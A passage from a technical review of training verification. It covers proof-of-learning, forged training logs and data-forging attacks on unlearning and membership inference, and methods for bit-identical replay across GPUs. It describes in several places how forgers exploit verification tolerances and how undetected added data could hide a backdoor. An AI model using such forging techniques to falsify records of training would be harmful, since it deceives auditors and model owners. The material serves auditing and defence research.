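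The successful attacks break the first two assumptions, because they all include updates that no training produced. Fang and colleagues found no way to break the assumption about how much computation a forgery takes. They first looked for an order of the training examples that would lead a new model to the stolen weights, but every example moved the model further away, both at the start and after 200 epochs. When they made artificial data instead, reducing the distance to the stolen weights tended to raise the training loss, and vice versa. They also designed an optimizer that combines past updates to approach the stolen weights. This shortened the distance, but the gap was still far too large after as much computation as an honest run. These failures are encouraging, but they cover only a few strategies on two small image classifiers. Reuel and colleagues list robustness to forgery and practicality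 for very large training runs as open problems for proof-of-learning.

### Different data, nearly the same update

A trainer can also report genuine checkpoints and lie about the data. In the one-weight model from the beginning, with a weight of 2, the input 3 with correct output 9 gives a gradient of −18. The input 1 with correct output 11 gives 2 × (2 − 11) × 1, which is also −18. The weight becomes 2.18 in both cases, so a verifier can't tell from the checkpoints which example the trainer used.

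In a real network, it is hard to find another batch with exactly the same gradient, but the tolerance allows a near match. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how this affects machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of somebody's data from a model. Instead of retraining, the developer can take the old record and replace each batch that contains the data, drawing many other batches at random and keeping the one whose gradient is closest to the original's. The weights stay the same, but the record now describes a run that never used the data. The paper concludes that such a log can't establish whether a model has unlearned an example.

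Forged logs can also help a developer who is accused of using somebody's data. Membership inference tests estimate from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training set. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used forged logs to deny the results of such tests. They made the method about a thousand times more efficient by reusing forged batches for many examples. Their logs were valid for at least 98.8 percent of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 percent in CIFAR-10. They could not make valid logs for outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data.

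A careful verifier would probably catch most of these forgeries. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in forged and honest records by replaying one training step at a time on four networks with up to 5.7 million weights. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the honest errors were at most about a millionth. Replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones.

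Replacing a single example in a large batch is easier, because the others dominate the average gradient. Lower precision also helps the forger by making honest errors larger. With bfloat16, a two-byte number format, honest errors rose to as much as 0.0006. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 then produced errors of about the same size, or ten times larger. Replacement worked best when the model already had a low loss on the example, because its gradient was small and another well-learned example could take its place. If an example appears in every epoch, the forger must replace it each time, including early in training, when its gradient is large.

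These results assume that the verifier knows how large honest errors are. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who measures errors of 10⁻⁸ on an RTX 4090 and uses that as the tolerance. An honest trainer with a Tesla V100 could then fail, because errors between the two GPUs reached 10⁻⁶. They also discuss Baluta and colleagues, who would accept no error because the same software, hardware and random seed can give identical results. Suliman and colleagues got zero error on a single type of GPU after turning off automatic tuning, but not between the two types.

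Dixit (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, supports the case for a small tolerance. He proved that the set of examples whose gradient matches a target within a tolerance ε shrinks in proportion to

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values in an example and r is a smaller number that depends on the model's gradients. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times smaller makes the set ten billion times smaller, so a random draw will almost never hit it. This bound covers only random draws, so it is less reassuring against a forger who deliberately adjusts an example towards the target. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving cryptographically that a model has unlearned data, adds defences against two known forging methods, random search and replacing an example with its nearest neighbour in the same class.

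### Shorter segments and a relative tolerance

Shorter segments allow a smaller tolerance, which stops the attack with altered pictures but not the one with a tiny learning rate. If the trainer saves a checkpoint at all 78,000 steps, the forger's gaps in the earlier example shrink from 0.09 to 0.0009, but the tolerance must still exceed the error in a single step of honest training, which is about 0.07 for ResNet-20. Saving checkpoints this often also takes a lot of storage.

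Zhang and colleagues suggest a smaller tolerance for the later part of the run, when honest errors are smaller, but add that a forger could respond by moving the later checkpoints closer together. Fang and colleagues instead scale the tolerance to the size of each update:

tolerance = α × the shorter of the claimed and the recomputed update

In the forgery with a tiny learning rate, the claimed update has length 0.09 and the recomputed one is almost zero. The tolerance is then almost zero too, so the segment fails. With α = 1, this rule rejected both this attack and the one with altered pictures. It also accepted all five honest runs with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, so it doesn't reject segments just because their steps are small.

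The rule is still fairly loose. With α = 1, two updates of equal length can pass even if their directions differ by almost 60 degrees. A smaller α would be stricter, but the noise limits how far the verifier can lower it. Fang and colleagues do not claim their tolerance is optimal, and they leave open whether a forger could get around even an optimal one.

### Unpredictable checks and data fixed in advance

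Whatever the tolerance, the verifier can't catch false segments it never checks. If a forger knows where the verifier will look, he can plant Q genuine updates there. The verifier can prevent this by choosing segments at random after the trainer has committed to its record. Keeping Q secret also makes forgery harder, but the forger can guess a high value and do more genuine work. Random selection may still miss false segments if the record contains only a few.

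Fang and colleagues also want the trainer to commit to all its data before submitting the record. A forger then has to prepare altered pictures for the whole run instead of only for the segments the verifier selects. This makes forgery more work but doesn't expose it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset itself. The trainer hashes every example, combines these hashes with a random number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. Public programs then generate the weights and the order from this seed, so changing one bit of one example changes both completely. A forger therefore can't choose starting weights close to the stolen ones. It also can't tailor an example to the checkpoint where it will be used, because editing the example would move it to a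 different place in the run. An honest trainer can still try several runs on the same data by changing the random number.

This method requires the data to exist before training. If the data arrives in large portions, the trainer can compute a new seed for each portion. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data as it learns.

### Testing what the model has just learned

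Choi and colleagues set a harder goal than proof-of-learning, which only has to withstand forgers who spend less than an honest trainer. They want to establish which data a trainer used even if it is willing to spend more computation on the lie than on the training. Recomputing segments is too expensive to do for the whole run, so they added a test that a verifier can apply to every segment. For each example and checkpoint, it calculates

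memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example

A model usually does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The examples the trainer lists for a segment should therefore show a jump in memorisation at the checkpoint that ends the segment.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The verifier tests one percent of the examples in each segment. They estimate that the new tests take 1.3 percent as much computation as the training run, assuming that running the model on an example takes a third as much as training on it.

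They then forged a record by placing the later checkpoints on a straight line between the fifth and the last. They positioned these false checkpoints so that the loss on held-out text looked normal, but the jumps in memorisation were missing. When they joined two separate runs, the model after the join showed no trace of the earlier segments.

The test can also estimate how much data a trainer skipped. The verifier finds the range that contains the tenth of the held-out examples with the smallest change in memorisation. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them also fall in this range, while few of the examples the model trained on do. If four percent of the listed examples fall there, the trainer skipped at most 0.04 / 0.10, or 40 percent, of them. In experiments with 0, 5, 50 and 95 percent of the data missing, this limit was close to the true share. Since it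 is only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to recompute the segment but doesn't establish fraud.

Secretly added data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. Adding 50 percent more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5 percent more text from the code-sharing site GitHub, made the weights move noticeably further, which would lead a verifier to recompute the segment. Smaller additions go undetected, so the test won't reveal a backdoor or a few copyrighted works. Memorisation was clearer in larger models, up to a billion weights, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Choi and colleagues tested only language models. They describe their methods as an opening proposal and do not claim provable security.

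### Two claims to the same model

In an ownership dispute, the verifier can compare the rival claimants' records. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) considers claimants who submit their training procedure as an executable program. A thief can then pull the weights towards the stolen model by hiding an extra term in the program. The original protocol forbids such a term, but a verifier who sees only a running program may not notice it.

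The attack first broke an earlier scheme that uses only statistics of the checkpoints. In one of its six tests, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints should be smaller in the honest record. With checkpoints five epochs apart, it was 0.021 in the honest record and 0.019 in the forged one, so this test favoured the forged record. The other five tests gave the same values for both.

In their own scheme, the verifier doesn't need the original training data. It uses each record to construct a small set of artificial pictures that would move the model along the claimed path. It then trains three new models on these pictures and measures their accuracy on real ones. Honest checkpoints contain more information about real data, so pictures constructed from them should be better training data. The verifier awards ownership to the claimant whose pictures lead to the highest accuracy.

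With the largest sets of artificial pictures, 500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, the honest record's accuracy was 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best of seven forgeries. With only 100 pictures on CIFAR-10, a forgery was more accurate than the honest record on all three networks, and almost twice as accurate on the smallest. The scheme picks the best of several records, so it can't help a client who has just one. Its security argument also assumes that finding data for a given update always takes more computation than running the training step. This is close to the unproved assumption about how much computation forgery takes.

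### Making forgery unprofitable

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol designed to make forgery unprofitable rather than to catch every forgery. The trainer receives a random seed, which fixes the order of the data, and publishes a hash of each checkpoint. The verifier reveals which segments it will recompute only after the trainer has finished. The seed depends on the trainer's identity, so someone who steals the record can't pass it off as their own.

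Suppose a job costs 100 and pays 150, so an honest trainer earns 50. A trainer who skips 30 percent of the segments spends 70. If the verifier recomputes one segment at random and pays nothing if it is false, the trainer's expected payment is 0.7 × 150 = 105, for an expected profit of 35. Skipping more lowers the profit further. When several trainers race for the same reward, one who cheats is also more likely to finish first, so the verifier has to check more segments. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of checks needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of epochs. It can stay constant if the trainer puts down a deposit about as large as the reward.

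The verifier also needs an incentive to check. If cheating is never profitable, nobody cheats, and a verifier can skip the checks, approve every record, and always be right. Zhao and colleagues proved that no system of payments can keep both sides reliably honest if checking costs something and the verifier reports only success or failure. They therefore include harmless deviations in the training and pay the verifier for each one it finds.

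Zhao and colleagues' guarantee covers lazy trainers but not malicious ones, who may gain more from a backdoor than from the fee. Their protocol requires the recomputed weights to match the recorded ones exactly, which removes the tolerance that earlier attacks exploited. They acknowledge that different machines may round differently, and suggest high precision and a tolerance too small for any meaningful attack.

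## Getting the same numbers from different machines

Zhao and colleagues' protocol, like any check that compares hashes, works only if honest machines produce identical weights. They often don't, because computers round almost every number they calculate, and different machines round at different points.

### How honest machines come to disagree

Training programs mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. FP32, the common four-byte format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. FP16 takes two bytes and keeps only 11 binary digits, so near its largest value, 65,504, neighbouring numbers are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add the FP16 numbers a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1 in two ways:

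(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503, but FP16 cannot represent that number. The machine rounds it back to −65,504, and the 1 disappears. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, so the result can depend on which numbers the machine adds first.

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them, which a GPU divides among many threads. Each thread adds up the values it holds, the threads in a group of 32 (64 on AMD's data-centre chips) combine their totals, and then the groups combine theirs (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*). Combining 4,096 numbers repeatedly in pairs takes 12 rounds of addition, compared with 4,095 when adding them one after another.

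The number of threads, the number of values per thread and the number of groups all affect the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Programs choose these settings for speed, often by timing many versions on the GPU they are using and keeping the fastest, so a different GPU can do different arithmetic. NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, cuBLAS, also chooses its method based on the size of the matrices, so the order can change with the batch size.

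Some programs let each thread add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that the order of these atomic additions depends on the GPU's scheduler, so two runs on the same GPU can differ.

Modern GPUs do most of their matrix arithmetic in special units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. A single instruction to these units multiplies two small blocks of numbers and adds up the products. The chip's circuits determine how the products are added, and software can't change this. The circuits differ between generations. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments that found 24-bit accumulation in NVIDIA's V100, 25-bit in the A100 and 26-bit in the H100.

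Machines can also get different results for a sum of two terms. Much of the arithmetic in training has the form a × b + c, which hardware can compute with one fused instruction that rounds once, or with two instructions that each round. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0.0029 with one rounding, but 0 if the machine first rounds the product from 1.5129 to 1.51. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that compilers fuse some of these operations and not others, and choose differently for different hardware.

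Numbers very close to zero cause another mismatch. FP32 numbers lose significant digits as they shrink below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Arithmetic on these subnormal numbers is slow, so some chips replace them with zero. Apple's GPUs do this, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default.

Many training programs also need random numbers, for example for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. The same seed can produce different numbers on different machines. Srivastava and colleagues gave five types of GPU the same seed and got identical lists of up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961 numbers, an older GPU's list differed from the rest, and at 69,633 a second one's did. They solved this by generating long lists in pieces of at most 40,960. Donaghy and colleagues instead calculate each random number from the seed and the number's position in the list, so the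 result doesn't depend on which thread calculates it.

### Repeatable on one machine, different on the next

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same result every time it runs on the same machine with the same software. A bitwise reproducible program also gives that result, to the last bit, on other kinds of hardware. The deterministic modes in common training software provide only determinism.

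Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version and the seed and turned on PyTorch's deterministic algorithms. Repeated runs on one type of GPU were then identical, but an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti each produced a different model. The final weights from different GPU types were about 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for runs that used the data in different orders.

Determinism holds only under certain conditions. Yang and colleagues point out that PyTorch limits its guarantee to one release on one platform. Intel's mathematics library, oneMKL, gives identical results only while the program, the processor instructions it uses and the number of threads stay the same, and keeping the instructions the same can more than halve its speed. A driver update can also change results, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code when the program loads.

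The simplest remedy, therefore, is for the verifier to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer, and to avoid atomic additions. But this rules out everyone with other hardware, and it gets harder as the equipment ages. The methods below are meant to remove this restriction.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

Differences between GPUs' results start in the last digits. If the trainer and the auditor both calculate in FP64, which has 53 binary digits of precision, and round each layer's output to FP32, the rounding should usually remove these differences. This fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if both parties round to two decimal places and the trainer gets 0.3450001 where the auditor gets 0.3449999, the trainer rounds to 0.35 and the auditor to 0.34. The rounded results differ by far more than the original ones.

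Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer record which way it rounded, so that the auditor can round the same way. Here the trainer logs "up", and the auditor also gets 0.35. Copying the direction can fail when the trainer's result is already close to a number in the target format. If the trainer gets 0.3400001, it rounds down to 0.34, but an auditor with 0.3399999 that also rounds down gets 0.33. The trainer therefore records a direction only if rounding moved the number by more than a threshold, and otherwise records "ignore".

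The right threshold depends on the operation. It has to be low enough to catch every case in which two GPUs could round differently, but a higher threshold produces more "ignore" entries, which compress better. Srivastava and colleagues search for it by running each operation on different GPUs. They found thresholds of 0.305 for convolutions, which add up many products, and 0.499 for normalization layers, measured in units of the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers. The rounding boundary is at 0.5, so for normalization the trainer records a direction only when the result is almost exactly halfway.

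The tests used ResNet-50, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, fine-tuned on Shakespeare. The final weights were identical for every pairing of the three GPU types. Rounding without a log was not enough to make the weights match.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training step | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's step with logging | 28 s | 11 s |
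| Auditor's step | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log per step, compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections by the auditor per step | about 25 | about 21 |

Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The baseline is a training step without rounding or writing to disk, but it may already use FP64. If so, the slowdown relative to normal FP32 training is larger.

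The log has an entry for every number that a layer outputs, in both the forward pass and the gradient computation. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte (3⁵ = 243 combinations). GPT-2's log has about 92 million entries per step, and the auditor needed only about one in four million of them, but nobody has found a reliable way to predict which ones it will need. Rounding off five more digits made the results agree without any corrections. Rounding off six more hardly affected the test loss, though training took longer.

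Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-2's log takes more than 140 times less storage than saving the weights at every step. But their batches held only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the log grows with the batch. With 16,000 tokens per batch, the same model's log would take roughly 600 MB per step, more than its weights in FP32. ResNet-50's log is already about as large as its weights. Arun and colleagues cite the coarser-rounding figure for GPT-2's log, 18 MB per step, but attribute it to the version with 1.5 billion weights, which makes the method appear to need far less storage relative to model size than it does. They also object that nothing guarantees the differences between GPUs will stay small enough for the log to correct.

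A dishonest trainer can use the log to influence the result a little. If it knows which GPU the auditor uses, it can find the outputs that fall near a rounding boundary on that GPU and choose which way each one is rounded. With 21 such outputs in a step, it can choose from 2²¹ (about two million) versions. All of them come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer can't insert a backdoor of its choice this way. The versions also differ much less than models trained on the same data in another order. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what a trainer could achieve by choosing carefully over a whole run.

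The analysis assumes that the auditor follows the log only when its own result is near a boundary, but the published correction step doesn't check this. An auditor should add the check, because without it the trainer could also shift outputs that are nowhere near a boundary.

### Adding in a fixed order

Both parties can also agree to add numbers in the same order on every machine, which makes a log unnecessary. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that does this for the operations in common language models. Its matrix multiplication works like this:

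```
for each row i of A:              # any order, in parallel
    for each column j of B:       # any order, in parallel
        total = 0
        for k = 0, 1, ..., K-1:   # always in this order
            total = total + A[i][k] * B[k][j]
        C[i][j] = total
```

Threads can compute different outputs at the same time because no output depends on another. Only the additions within each output have to happen in order. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns gives more than a million outputs, which is plenty of parallel work. With 256 rows and columns there are only 65,536, and multiplying them this way took about 200 percent longer than with NVIDIA's software. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the slowdown on large matrices. Its introduction gives under 30 percent, but its benchmarks show 60 or 70 percent on an RTX 3090.

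The library also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential, since different chips may approximate them differently. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer complete models took than with ordinary PyTorch on the same GPU:

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
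| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% |

For Llama-8B, the last column refers to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. A ten-hour Llama-1B training job on the A100 would take about 17 hours, and a ten-hour job on the T4 would take 47. DistilBERT did badly on both GPUs because its operations are small and the developers had not optimized some of them.

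In 2025 the RepOps library supported only FP32 on a single GPU. Arun and colleagues chose FP32 because most hardware follows the IEEE 754 standard for it, which fixes the result of each individual operation. Their benchmarks compare RepOps with FP32 training, but most large models train in two-byte formats on tensor cores, which is much faster.

Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, later compared an extended version of RepOps with PyTorch in bfloat16 (BF16). On a machine with eight H100s, PyTorch was 12.2 times faster than RepOps in BF16 and 6.8 times faster than a RepOps version that uses 8-bit integers for most of the multiplication. The integer version can use tensor cores because integer sums are exact in any order, as long as they fit in the accumulator.

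The newer RepOps also runs on CPUs and Apple's GPUs. To get the same bits everywhere, it limits itself to what the least capable hardware can do. It turns subnormal numbers into zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs do, and it never fuses a multiplication with an addition.

### Sums that come out the same in any order

Tensor cores from different vendors round differently inside a single instruction, so fixing the order of additions in software doesn't help. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by ensuring that the sums need no rounding. Its method is for MXFP4, which stores each number in four bits. The available values are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, and each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale.

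With so few values, every product in a sum is a whole multiple of some common unit. Suppose the products are 6, −9 and 4 units. Any order of addition gives 1, and no intermediate total needs rounding. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, so the hardware's sum is exact in any order if

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

where the a's and b's are the numbers being multiplied, in whole units. Calculating this for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. The program first tries a quicker upper bound: it adds up the absolute values of the a's and multiplies the total by the largest absolute b. If this and two stricter checks fail, it recomputes the output exactly with slower arithmetic. In training on educational web text, 99.2 percent of the outputs met the condition.

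The program skips the quick route and uses exact arithmetic for the attention layers and for nearly all the multiplications that produce weight gradients. Together, these operations make up 46 to 68 percent of the matrix arithmetic.

Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, and got bit-for-bit identical weights and optimizer state on both. With the vendors' own software, the two machines' losses differed from the first step onward, typically by about one percent and at worst by 20 percent. For the larger batches on the MI350X, exact sums made training steps 12 to 61 percent slower than ordinary MXFP4, but still at least as fast as BF16.

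These figures are much better than those for RepOps, but the client has to accept a model trained in four-bit arithmetic. The slowdown also depends on the data. Steps took 16 to 22 percent longer on program code than on web text, mainly because more outputs needed exact arithmetic. Formats with more digits would fail the quick check more often.

### Imitating the trainer's chip

Rounding logs, fixed orders of operations and exact sums all slow down the trainer, even if nobody checks its work. Hawkeye, a program by Badash and colleagues, moves the extra work to the verifier. It copies the rounding behaviour of a particular NVIDIA tensor core, so that an ordinary processor can repeat the multiplication exactly. The trainer only has to say which GPU it used.

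NVIDIA doesn't publish all the details, so Badash and colleagues worked them out with chosen inputs. To measure how many digits the unit keeps, for example, they have it add 1, −1 and a tiny number. If the result is the tiny number instead of 0, the unit must have kept digits that small while handling the 1. On Ampere chips such as the A100, the result is 2⁻²⁴ when the tiny number is 2⁻²⁴, but 0 when it is 2⁻²⁵. When the tiny number is 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, the result is 2⁻²⁴, so the unit cuts off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

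One test for the order of addition puts large numbers that cancel out in some of the positions and tiny numbers in the others. If the total still includes the tiny numbers in full, the unit must add the large ones separately first. On Ampere, the unit adds the previous total and the first eight products together in one sum, then adds the remaining eight products to the result. On Hopper, the generation of the H100, it adds all sixteen products in a single sum, which keeps one more digit. Other tests showed when the unit adjusts the exponent, how it handles subnormal numbers and what happens when a sum exceeds the range of FP32.

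Badash and colleagues report that the same four products add up to 0 on an L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an A100. They also found that the two GPU generations add in the same way, and by the rules they recovered, the sum should be 0 on both. The difference may therefore come from the software that ran the example.

The simulators matched the hardware in all 100,000 multiplications of random 16-by-16 matrices. They cover FP16, BF16 and the one-byte format FP8. Replay is slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, one training step of an 8-billion-weight model on 16 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about three days, if each token needs one multiplication per weight in the forward pass and two more for the gradient. The code is not optimized, and a GPU version should be faster, but for now the method suits a verifier who has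 to check only a few operations.

Hawkeye covers only the tensor core. The software around it splits a large multiplication into blocks and adds the results in a particular order, and a verifier has to reproduce both the split and the order. Badash and colleagues have not yet used their simulators in a complete model, and say that convolutions and attention need further work. If the trainer's software uses atomic additions, no simulator can recover their order. The trainer would have to avoid them, which may slow down training.

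Yang and colleagues have since filled some of the gaps. They worked out how cuBLAS divides its multiplications and wrote an open version that gives identical results on the H100, GB200 and GB300, except where they found a bug in cuBLAS. It runs on the GPU at about the speed of standard software, so a verifier with suitable hardware doesn't need the slow simulation. They also built a program that compares the compiled code of two versions of an operation to determine whether they will always give the same bits.

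*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) provides simulators for the V100, A100, H100 and B200, each tested on ten million random inputs. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* extends them to AMD's chips from the MI100 to the MI300X.

### Accepting results within an error bound

A verifier can also accept results that are not bit-identical if the difference is small enough for rounding to explain. Proof-of-learning applies such a tolerance to the weights after a whole segment of training, and forgers have exploited it. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets separate limits for each operation, where results from honest machines differ much less.

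One of their limits comes from theory. If a machine adds n numbers one after another, the error is at most

γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for FP32. For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024, which allows for the unlikely case in which every rounding error is as large as possible and has the same sign. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and a smaller γ of about 4u√n, or 0.000015, is enough with at least 99.9 percent confidence.

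In practice, results differ by even less than the theoretical limits allow. Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of GPU, measured how much the results of every operation differed, and set their limits at three times the largest differences. For language models, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

They then attacked their own method, trying to change the model's answer by altering intermediate results without exceeding the limits. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, even when those were made three times looser, and all 1,000 honest runs per model passed. Some attacks did succeed against the theoretical limits. With limits that assume independent errors, up to 2.4 percent of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded. With worst-case limits, up to 12.6 percent succeeded on Qwen and up to 59 percent on BERT-large,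 an older language model.

The trainer needs only PyTorch's deterministic settings, which slowed the Qwen model by 0.3 percent. The verifier has to measure the limits again for each new type of GPU or software version. The tests ran in FP32 with faster, less precise modes switched off. The theoretical limits depend on IEEE 754 arithmetic, which tensor cores don't follow.

Yao and colleagues designed their method to check a model's answers and only sketched how to extend it to training. They found that errors did not build up from one operation to the next within a single pass through a model. Training is harder to check because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. A dishonest trainer could use the permitted error at every step to push the weights in the same direction, and Yao and colleagues did not test this in their attacks. Methods that give identical bits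 have a clear advantage for training because they leave no permitted error to exploit, apart from the few rounding choices in a log.

### What each method costs

The slowdowns below are relative to different baselines. The baselines for rounding logs and the 2025 version of RepOps are slower forms of training than the baseline for the 2026 version.

| Method | Who pays | How much | Hardware tested | Number formats |
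|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs | Trainer and auditor | 1.2–1.4 times the training time for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor; 18–96 MB of log per step | A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | FP64, rounded to FP32 |
| Fixed order (RepOps, 2025) | Everyone who runs the job | 1.7–4.7 times the training time for Llama-1B | T4, RTX 3090, A100 | FP32 |
| Fixed order (RepOps, 2026) | Everyone who runs the job | 6.8 times the training time with 8-bit integers, 12.2 times in BF16 | H100 for speed; also runs on Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 8-bit integers, BF16 |
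| Exact sums (CertiSum) | Everyone who runs the job | 1.12–1.61 times the time of ordinary MXFP4, for larger batches | MI350X, GB200 | MXFP4 |
| Simulated tensor cores (Hawkeye) | Verifier | 41–53 seconds per 4,096-by-4,096 multiplication | Ampere, Lovelace and Hopper chips | FP16, BF16, FP8 |
| Rebuilt cuBLAS multiplication | Verifier | About the speed of standard software | H100, GB200, GB300 | FP16, BF16, FP8 |
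| Error bounds (TAO) | Mostly the verifier | 0.3% for the party that runs the model; the verifier measures limits and repeats the work | RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100, H100 | FP32 |

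## Replaying a many-GPU training run on one machine

A large training run divides its data among many GPUs and adds up their gradients over a network. How the data is divided and the order in which the gradients are added usually depend on how many machines take part. A verifier with a single GPU therefore has to reproduce both, as well as match the numbers each chip computes.

In September 2026 Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights whose training anyone can check step by step. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 48 H100 GPUs in six servers, or nodes, of eight GPUs each. Gensyn published the dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash of the training state for every step. Its audit program repeats a chosen step on one machine, which can be an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, so the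 auditor can compare the result with the published hash.

### How a cluster changes the result

All 48 GPUs trained the same model on different text. During most of the run, a step covered 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or 4.72 million tokens. Each GPU processed 24 of these sequences in six micro-batches of four and added up the six gradients. The eight GPUs in each node then combined their gradients, and the six nodes combined theirs.

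With ordinary software, the text in a given batch depends on the cluster. Each GPU typically has its own part of the dataset and its own random number generator, so a run on 32 GPUs reads the data in a different order from a run on 48. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, also adds gradients in an order that depends on the number of GPUs and how they are connected. Adding the same gradients on a single device gives a result that differs by about one part in 100 billion, which is enough to change the hash.

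### One stream of data for any number of GPUs

Open-1B's data program first arranges the text for the whole run in a single sequence that does not depend on the number of GPUs. A random number generator that depends only on the run's seed, 42, picks which collection the next document comes from: general web pages, educational web pages, code, or science and mathematics. Other generators shuffle the files in each collection and the documents in each file. Their seeds include a SHA-256 hash of the collection's name rather than Python's built-in hash, which can give the same name a different value each time the program starts.

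The program joins the documents end to end, with a separator after each, and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model reads the first 4,096 tokens of each window and learns to predict the token that follows each one.

The program divides the windows among the GPUs only after this, assigning them in turn. With four GPUs, the first one gets windows 0, 4, 8 and so on. With two GPUs, it gets 0, 2, 4 and so on. The step uses the same windows either way, and a single machine can work through all of them. The number of GPUs must divide the number of micro-batches evenly, or some GPUs will sit idle. A step in the main part of the run has 288 micro-batches, so 48 GPUs get six each and 32 would get nine, but 40 would not work because it does not divide 288 evenly.

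An auditor can check a late step without regenerating all the text before it, because the program saves its position in a small record. The record contains the number of documents taken from each collection, the state of the generator that picks the collections, and any leftover text that did not fill a window.

### Adding gradients in the cluster's order

Each GPU in a node stores an eighth of the weights and optimizer state, so it needs the node's combined gradient only for that eighth. NCCL normally adds numbers while it moves them between GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues separated the two steps. The GPUs first exchange the pieces of gradient they need, without any arithmetic. Each GPU then adds its eight pieces, always in order from GPU 0's to GPU 7's.

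The nodes combine their results in pairs, then in pairs of pairs. With six nodes, the first four form one block and the last two form another, and the program adds the two blocks' results at the end.

A simpler remedy is to make NCCL use the same method every time. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable reinforcement learning, gives settings that restrict NCCL to a ring, in which partial sums travel from one GPU to the next. This helps a team repeat its own experiments, but an auditor with one GPU would still have to work out the order in which the ring added each number.

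The audit program knows the order and follows it. Suppose a cluster has two nodes with two GPUs each. GPUs 0 and 1 are in the first node, GPUs 2 and 3 are in the second, and their gradients are g₀ to g₃. The program plays each GPU's part in turn:

1. It runs GPU 0's micro-batches one after another and averages their gradients to get g₀.
2. It does the same for GPU 1, adds g₁ to g₀ and halves the sum, which gives the first node's average.
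3. It repeats this for GPUs 2 and 3 to get the second node's average.
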